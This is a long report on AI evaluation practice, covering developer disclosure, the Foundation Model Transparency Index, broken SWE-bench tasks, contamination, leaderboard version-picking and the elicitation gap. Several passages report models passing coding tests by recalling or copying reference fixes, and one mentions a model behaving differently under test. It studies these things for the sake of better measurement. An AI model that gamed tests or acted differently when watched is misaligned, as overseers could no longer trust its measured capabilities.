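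Developers still publish long documents about their models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 such reports up to September 2026, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Some companies also still release model weights, but rarely what others would need to reproduce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of a national model, so an organization with no commercial lead to protect can disclose everything.

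### Competition, misuse and the answers to them

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that OpenAI kept details of GPT-4 secret mainly because of competition, and that safety would become a more important reason later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

Companies have a good competitive reason to hide a training method, which rivals could copy, but little competitive reason to hide the prompt for a mathematics test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that disclosure varied so widely among companies in the same market that each company's own choice must explain much of the variation. IBM disclosed nearly everything the index asked about, including a cost of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. But that was a small model well behind the leaders, so IBM risked less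 by describing it.

Safety can also justify withholding some test materials. For example, the questions used to test whether a model can help make a pathogen might help an attacker. Disclosing the settings for an ordinary programming test carries few such dangers. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their weights from theft, where secrecy would be easier to defend, yet cite security when they decline to disclose other information.

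Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies fear lawsuits, a motive they have less reason to publicize. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from naming their training data, and a published list of a model's risks could help someone sue. One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy to write the report.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman promising to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie proposes that companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a figure they already have. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that these summaries leave out the decisions behind the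 data. Developers also keep secret some of the evidence for their safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from secret evidence.

### What an outsider needs to rerun a score

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two published SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points, although both appeared to be for the same model. One report had used the benchmark's official scaffold and the other its own, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. Neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know which to cite.

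To repeat a test like this, an outsider needs seven pieces of information.

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | The provider may since have given the same name to a different model. |
| Prompts | Different instructions or worked examples can raise or lower the score. |
| Sampling settings | A lower reasoning setting can weaken the answers, and a tighter length limit can cut them off. |
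| Tools and scaffold | The outsider's software may offer fewer tools or stop the model sooner. |
| Number of attempts | The outsider may compare one attempt with the best of five. |
| Grader | Another grading program or model may mark the same answers differently. |
| Test subset | The outsider may run harder or easier tasks than the developer did. |

Leaving a few tasks out of a test can matter when models have similar scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified and explained that it had left out 23 of the 500 tasks because its systems could not run them. With this disclosure, readers could work out that counting the 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. Otherwise, an outsider who ran all 500 tasks could have got a score 2.5 points lower without knowing why.

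Research papers often omit details about their graders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that used a language model to judge which of several systems did better. Only 146 of them (64.3%) named the judging model and stated the number of test items. For the other 81, readers cannot calculate how large a difference between systems would have to be to be meaningful.

A paper may identify its test environment by a label, but the label's owner can later attach it to different software. A digest, an identifier calculated from the software itself, changes whenever the software does. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that none of the eight agent-benchmark papers they examined gave a digest.

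An outsider usually can't fill these gaps by trying every possibility. If each of the seven items has only three plausible values, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and one full run of an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars.

These gaps in disclosure therefore make it harder to refute an inflated score than to confirm a sound one. If an outsider guesses the settings and gets the published score, the claim becomes more credible, but if the outsider gets a lower score, the developer can always reply that the settings were wrong. On agent tests, where scores depend heavily on the scaffold, an outsider may be unable to refute even a large exaggeration.

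### When the model changes or disappears

Outside researchers who test a closed model also depend on its provider to keep that version available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early programming model that shares its name with OpenAI's current coding tool. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that about 100 papers had used the model. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available to those who applied for access, but the episode showed that a company could, in less than a week, make it impossible to rerun the experiments in many papers.

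A model can also change while its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They first reported that its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Kapoor and Narayanan then noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's guesses, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the mistake because the test data and the model's answers were public.

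Many providers now sell dated model versions that should not change until the provider retires them. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi found several papers that gave only a general name such as "gpt-4o" and no test date, so readers cannot tell which version produced the results. Wan and colleagues found that six of 13 companies did not explain how they number and retire versions, although all 13 published a change log. Researchers can avoid the problem by using models with downloadable weights, since a saved copy doesn't change.

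### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index gives each developer one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concern making the model (such as data, computing power and energy), 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its use. Two team members scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

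The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Of the largest developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

The team changed both the items and the companies between 2024 and 2025, so these averages don't show that disclosure fell by 18 points in a year. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 items as the first edition. In 2025 the team added 55 items, changed 36 and kept nine unchanged. It also made some items stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for saying that its model generates text, but now has to list the specific abilities it trained the model for.

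The choice of companies also lowered the average. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and all four scored below 35. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025. Meta and the French company Mistral, which lost 29 and 37 points, account for all of that fall. The other seven rose slightly on average because large gains by IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, outweighed the losses of the rest.

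The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team searched public documents for six important companies that did not submit one, including Anthropic and Mistral. In 2024, the reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items per company, so a company that doesn't submit one probably scores lower.

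Specific reversals are better evidence of a decline than the averages. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the three highest scorers. Fewer companies described their training stages than in earlier editions.

The overall score is also a poor guide to whether outsiders can check a company's test results. An item on water use counts as much as one on test prompts, and Writer scored 72 without releasing the code and prompts for its capability tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material was also in the training data. Outsiders with access to a model can measure most of the other things that affect a test score,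 but they need the training data to measure overlap directly.

The 2025 edition came out in December 2025 and covered models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

### Two audits of published results

Two studies from 2026 examined test results and benchmark papers rather than companies. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked whether about 102,000 results for 5,816 models were reported with basic settings. For most tests, they looked only for the temperature and the maximum output length. Across all models, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings they looked for, as did 202 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

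Other organizations reported 186 of the 213 results, so OpenAI is not responsible for most of the GPT-5 gap. But in 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

The two settings are a rough test of whether someone could repeat a result. OpenAI does not let customers choose GPT-5's temperature, so a tester who left it out may have had nothing to report. The reasoning setting matters more for such a model, but Reuel and colleagues did not make it a basic requirement. They also relied on a shared database, and some sources may have published settings that were not entered there. The 96.5% figure therefore probably overstates how often the information is missing altogether, though it reflects what a reader of the database would find.

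When reports omit test settings, readers can't explain large disagreements between scores. Three organizations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Chance cannot plausibly produce a gap of 14 points on 500 problems. The testers may have used different reasoning settings or different versions of the model, but readers who see only the scores can't tell whether they did.

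Such disagreements may be common. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these may not be real disagreements, because the software that matched differently spelled benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check and may have compared results from different tests.

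Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited 12 well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how well it and its public code described the test, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older papers on static tests, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so readers could not tell whether a model succeeded cheaply or only after many attempts.

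Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the scaffold, which only agent tests have. But the agent papers scored 0.44 on that item, above their overall average, so without it their average would fall to 0.36 and the gap would widen slightly. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, partly because it came out before most of the scaffolds people now use with the benchmark.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another scorer could reasonably have changed two or three marks. The audit covers so few papers that it is weak evidence about benchmark research in general. It also doesn't include developers' own reports, which may describe more or less than the paper that introduced the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they recommend that test software record the settings automatically.

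### Results that outsiders can check without the model

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

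In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the conjecture and that the author has not added an extra assumption. The proof's validity does not depend on which prompt produced it or whether the model had seen similar proofs in training.

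Lean cannot show whether the idea is new, so people rely on experts to judge that. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The proof also doesn't reveal how reliably the model can do such work. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

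1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. A model that succeeds nine times out of ten will probably need only one attempt. Both could produce the same proof, but a mathematician deciding whether to use a model would want to know its success rate. A developer can also try many famous problems and announce only those that the model solves. To estimate the model's ability, outsiders would need to know the number of attempts, their cost, the problems on which it failed and the help that people gave it.

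A dispute over a biological discovery is mainly about the help that humans gave the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

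Biologists can test whether the enzyme system exists and what it does, much as mathematicians can check a proof, but those tests would not show whether the agents chose where to look or followed a person's hint. An agent that finds a promising system among millions of sequences has shown much more ability than one that confirms a scientist's guess, even if both end with the same enzyme. Outsiders could judge which happened from a complete record of the instructions people gave, the leads the agents dropped and the times someone stepped in. A selection from that record would be much less useful because it could leave out a hint.

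## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks that leak or break give false readings in both directions

A developer can disclose every setting of a test and still report a misleading score, because the test may be faulty. Some benchmarks mark correct answers wrong, which makes models look weaker than they are. Others make models look stronger by accepting incomplete answers or including questions that the models saw in training. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, because OpenAI audited two of its successors and published the results.

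### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone reported a problem on GitHub, and a programmer submitted a fix along with tests to confirm it. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its own repair must pass the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, which check that the problem is gone. It must also pass tests that passed both before and after, which check that nothing else broke.

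This gives researchers realistic tasks that a computer can grade. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular repair, not to judge other people's solutions. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the report describes a function that ignores one of its options. The maintainers decided to retire the option and display a warning, whose wording they settled in a discussion the model can't see. The test requires that exact wording, so a model that made the option work instead would fail.

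OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act on their own, but worried that flawed tasks hid what the models could do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three programmers rated each task separately, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of these tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators picked 500 from the rest.

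GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were easier on average. Fewer than 10% would take an experienced programmer over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones. OpenAI released all the programmers' ratings, so anyone could check the selection.

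### The faults that three reviewers missed

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

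The tests were too strict in 49 of the 82. One task, from the code checker pylint, requires diagrams to include type information. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails immediately.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a repair to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs in one function. The description covers only one bug but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The last seven tasks had other faults.

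The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit was also unlikely to find the opposite fault, a test so lax that it accepts a bad repair. Most tasks with such tests would be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, which OpenAI did not review.

### What a score of 80.9% means

If the 82 flawed tasks are practically impossible for a model that works only from the description, the highest score an honest solver can get is

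(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%.

A score of 80.9% would then mean that the model solved about 97% of the sound tasks. The slowdown would also be an illusion. The published score rose by only six points in six months, but the gap to the ceiling would have shrunk from 8.7 points to 2.7, so the best models would have eliminated more than two-thirds of their remaining failures on sound tasks.

But models do pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If 31 of the roughly 404 successes behind a score of 80.9% came from such tasks, the model solved only about 89% of the sound ones. Its failure rate on sound tasks would then be about 11%, more than three times the 3% implied by a 97% success rate, though the published score would be the same.

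GPT-5.2 seems to have passed at least one of these tasks with the help of memory. The tests for a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

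OpenAI then looked for memorized answers more systematically. It had GPT-5 question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task, over 15 turns of conversation. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their reference solutions. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the repair and the line numbers it changed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

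This proves that models from three companies were contaminated, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can recite a repair when prompted might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming. Its evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that when scores are near the benchmark's ceiling, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from better programming or from memorization.

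### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro as well.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of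 the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones are worth 70 points. A model that scores 80.3% must then have got at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. That minimum is 7.7 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers'. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it got about 17 points from broken ones, and so passed more than half of them.

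Some of these points have an innocent explanation, because a task also counts as broken if its tests check too little and let an incomplete repair pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. But even a model that passed all those tasks would need at least 5.0 more points by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents', from tasks broken by overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

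A model can pass a few of these honestly, because a strict test sometimes requires the solution that most programmers would write anyway. It can also remember the fix or look it up. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history. After a different test replaced it, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither model had changed.

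OpenAI deserves credit for these audits, in which it published strong evidence against a benchmark it had helped create (Verified) and one it had told other developers to adopt (Pro). But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that, unlike in 2024, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone and learn whether a model had solved 89% of them or 97%.

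Publishing the verdicts would also settle whether OpenAI's reviewers were too harsh, because outsiders could check them. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for its own reasons, so there is no need to suspect the audit.

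Ganhotra also points out that developers knew about the problem and kept using the scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it included a note about evidence of memorization beside the model's score on Pro, and Anthropic included a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, a record of such checks.

### Why the errors don't simply cancel

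A little algebra shows how strict and lax tests combine. Suppose that a model can solve a share a of the sound tasks. A share b of the benchmark has overly strict tests, which the model passes with probability g, and a share w has lax tests, which it passes with probability h. Its expected score is

S = (1 − b − w)a + bg + wh,

and the error in the score is

S − a = b(g − a) + w(h − a).

The first term is negative when the model does worse on the strict tests than on sound ones, and the second is positive when it does better on the lax ones. For example, suppose 20% of the tasks have strict tests, which models always fail, and 10% have lax tests, which they always pass. The score is then 0.7a + 0.1. A weak model that solves 20% of sound tasks scores 24%, and a strong one that solves 90% scores 73%. The benchmark slightly overstates the weak model's ability, badly understates the strong one's,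 and shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 49. The errors cancel exactly only for a model that solves a third of the sound tasks.

Now suppose the strong model has memorized the solutions to the strict tasks. Its score rises from 73% to 93%, although it is no better at programming. A reader who knew only that the benchmark was flawed could not tell whether a published score was too low or too high.

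This may be why OpenAI's concern changed. In 2024, models failed most of the unfair tasks, and the original SWE-bench mainly understated their ability. By 2026, models had begun to pass such tasks, some of them from memory, so a high score could also overstate their ability.

### Memorized arithmetic and wrong answer keys

One way to measure contamination is to write a new version of the test, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the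 old ones in 15 minutes. So if a model did worse on the new problems, extra difficulty was probably not the reason.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, with consistent drops in Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k also tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But the best models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had real ability despite its inflated GSM8k score.

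A strong model can solve a school arithmetic problem it has never seen, so memorizing the answer adds little to its score. Memorization probably matters much more on a programming task whose tests require a function name that the description never mentions, because even a highly skilled model can't work out the name from the description. The share of test questions that appear in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much contamination inflates a score.

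Faulty answer keys also distort scores on much harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answer to 16 was wrong or physically impossible. The review chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate across the whole exam may be quite different. On these 16 questions, a model is marked wrong for a correct answer and gets the point only if it makes the same mistake as the question's writer or has memorized the answer key.

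### The best of 27 versions

A company can also climb a ranking by choosing which of its models to enter. Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, lets people ask a question, shows them answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a fraction

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

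In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several team members worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, as they acknowledge. The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a second entry could raise the best score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

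LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as people voted on the released model. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It rejected a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed much larger gains. Singh and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about those gains, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

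The operators are right about identical copies. The scores of the two copies had standard errors of about 11 points, so the best of 27 such scores would be roughly 20 points too high on average, but fresh votes would gradually correct the error. When the versions really differ, fresh votes don't remove the advantage, because the company has found the version that Arena's voters prefer. That version may not be the better model for other purposes.

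Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that gains on Arena can fail to carry over to other tasks. When they trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model to judge the answers, so the gain on Arena itself could be different.

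The programmer Simon Willison found the operators' first replies disappointing because they did not address the hidden scores. If a company can withdraw 26 results and publish the best, the public loses information about how good its models usually are. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. That would deal with the statistical error, but it would not reveal the other scores.

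### A correct score can still answer the wrong question

Even a benchmark with sound questions and no leaks may not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of validity. Most papers defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For example, researchers disagree about what counts as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks for it may measure different things.

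Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. More realism would help, but SWE-bench took its tasks from real software projects and still graded many of them badly. The review covered papers from six academic conferences up to 2024, so it is weaker evidence about benchmarks that companies build and publish.

Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice with GSM8k. They consider the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but say people need to be clearer when they treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

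A score can also mislead if it counts a single success where users need consistent ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

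Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time.

The exam over-represents easy questions that models get wrong, because the team kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, and it looked for failures that people would find shocking. The results show that leading models still make elementary mistakes, especially in reading pictures, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. They don't measure how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

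### Public tests leak, and private tests hide their faults

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private tests to its Intelligence Index "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to be informative. Since October, 60% of the index has used private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

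With the new version, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have relied more on material resembling the public tests. But Artificial Analysis changed both the tasks and their secrecy, and harder tasks could also have widened the gap.

One of the new private tests shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) asks models to make changes to real software and grades them by criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to judge whether they would accept them. This should avoid the narrow tests that spoiled SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while xAI's Grok 4.7 fell further, from 47.6% to 28.6%. The new reference solutions change 67% more files on average, so Grok may have fallen further because it is worse at large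 tasks. Or it may have been better prepared for the old tasks.

Outsiders would need the tasks to find out. They would also need them to check the grading, which matters because Cognition sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such systems. If 30% of a private benchmark were broken, as OpenAI estimated for Pro's public tasks, only its owner could discover it. Some developers go further and advertise scores on internal benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a test called Expert-SWE without describing how it chose or vetted the tasks.

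Keeping a benchmark private may not keep it useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks, classed 29 as saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They divided the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders' scores converge. They counted a benchmark as saturated if this index was at least 0.7.

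The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference in saturation rates would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11 by Fisher's exact test).

The total of 29 also depends on how the standard error was calculated. The calculation used the square root of the number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results, and 500 tasks counted as about 22. A 500-task benchmark on which the leaders score around 80% therefore counts as saturated if the first and fifth models are within about 7 points. If all 500 tasks counted, the threshold would be about 1.5 points.

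Saturation is also different from contamination. The leading models' scores can converge on a private test because the models have all mastered the skill, in which case the scores are correct. So the study gives test makers a reason not to expect a private benchmark to last, but it doesn't show that private questions leak as much as public ones.

A private test can leak too, because anyone who uses it on a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers would probably not train on their arithmetic problems, but kept a few unused in case they did. They also promised to publish the whole set in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%. A fixed date means outsiders can eventually look for errors, though by then people may have relied on the scores for a year.

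Kelly and colleagues instead published about a fifth of their questions immediately and kept the rest private. Because they chose the public questions to represent the whole set, outsiders can use them to estimate how many of the hidden questions are faulty. The public questions can also give early warning of contamination, since a model that has memorized them should do better on them than on the hidden ones.

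## 2024 to 2026: tests and papers that understate AI systems

The crises in psychology and cancer biology were mainly about false positives, but AI researchers also have to worry about false negatives. When a model fails a test, even one with no broken tasks, the reason may be that the tester used an old model or a poor configuration.

A single correct proof from a model therefore settles whether AI can write it. If the model fails, someone else may still succeed with a newer model, better tools or more attempts, so the claim that AI can't do something needs far more evidence than one failed test. The closest parallel in the other sciences is the cancer experiment in which too few cells carried the gene to test the original claim. The people running that experiment knew it had gone wrong, but a badly configured model usually still gives an answer, so a tester may mark it wrong without noticing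 the configuration problem.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the best performance testers could get from it. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, which runs safety tests on AI models, describes elicitation as an unsolved research question. The paper points out that testers have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, and no way to set an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that behaves differently under test would make this worse. The paper compares the problem to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers search for them before a release, but users usually find one within hours or days.

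Anyone can dismiss a model's failure as poor elicitation if a better configuration is always possible. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to limit this excuse by sorting failures. It calls a failure "spurious" if an easy fix would work on almost any task, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model gives up with most of its budget left. A failure is "real" if there is no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. Some failures are trade-offs, where a change that helps on one kind of task hurts performance on another. METR advises testers to improve the configuration on practice tasks, run the actual test, and then correct only the spurious failures. It called these guidelines informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups.

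METR (2024) also measured how much elicitation can improve performance. It tested a series of agents built on GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering questions with the help of the web. In a simple agent, the model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, while the June 2023 version, which had that training, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

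OpenAI's training therefore made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, while METR's own work added little. METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent.

More recent models gain much more from one simple change, a larger budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured this on hacking exercises in *More compute, more capability*. It reports the results as a time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The leading models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

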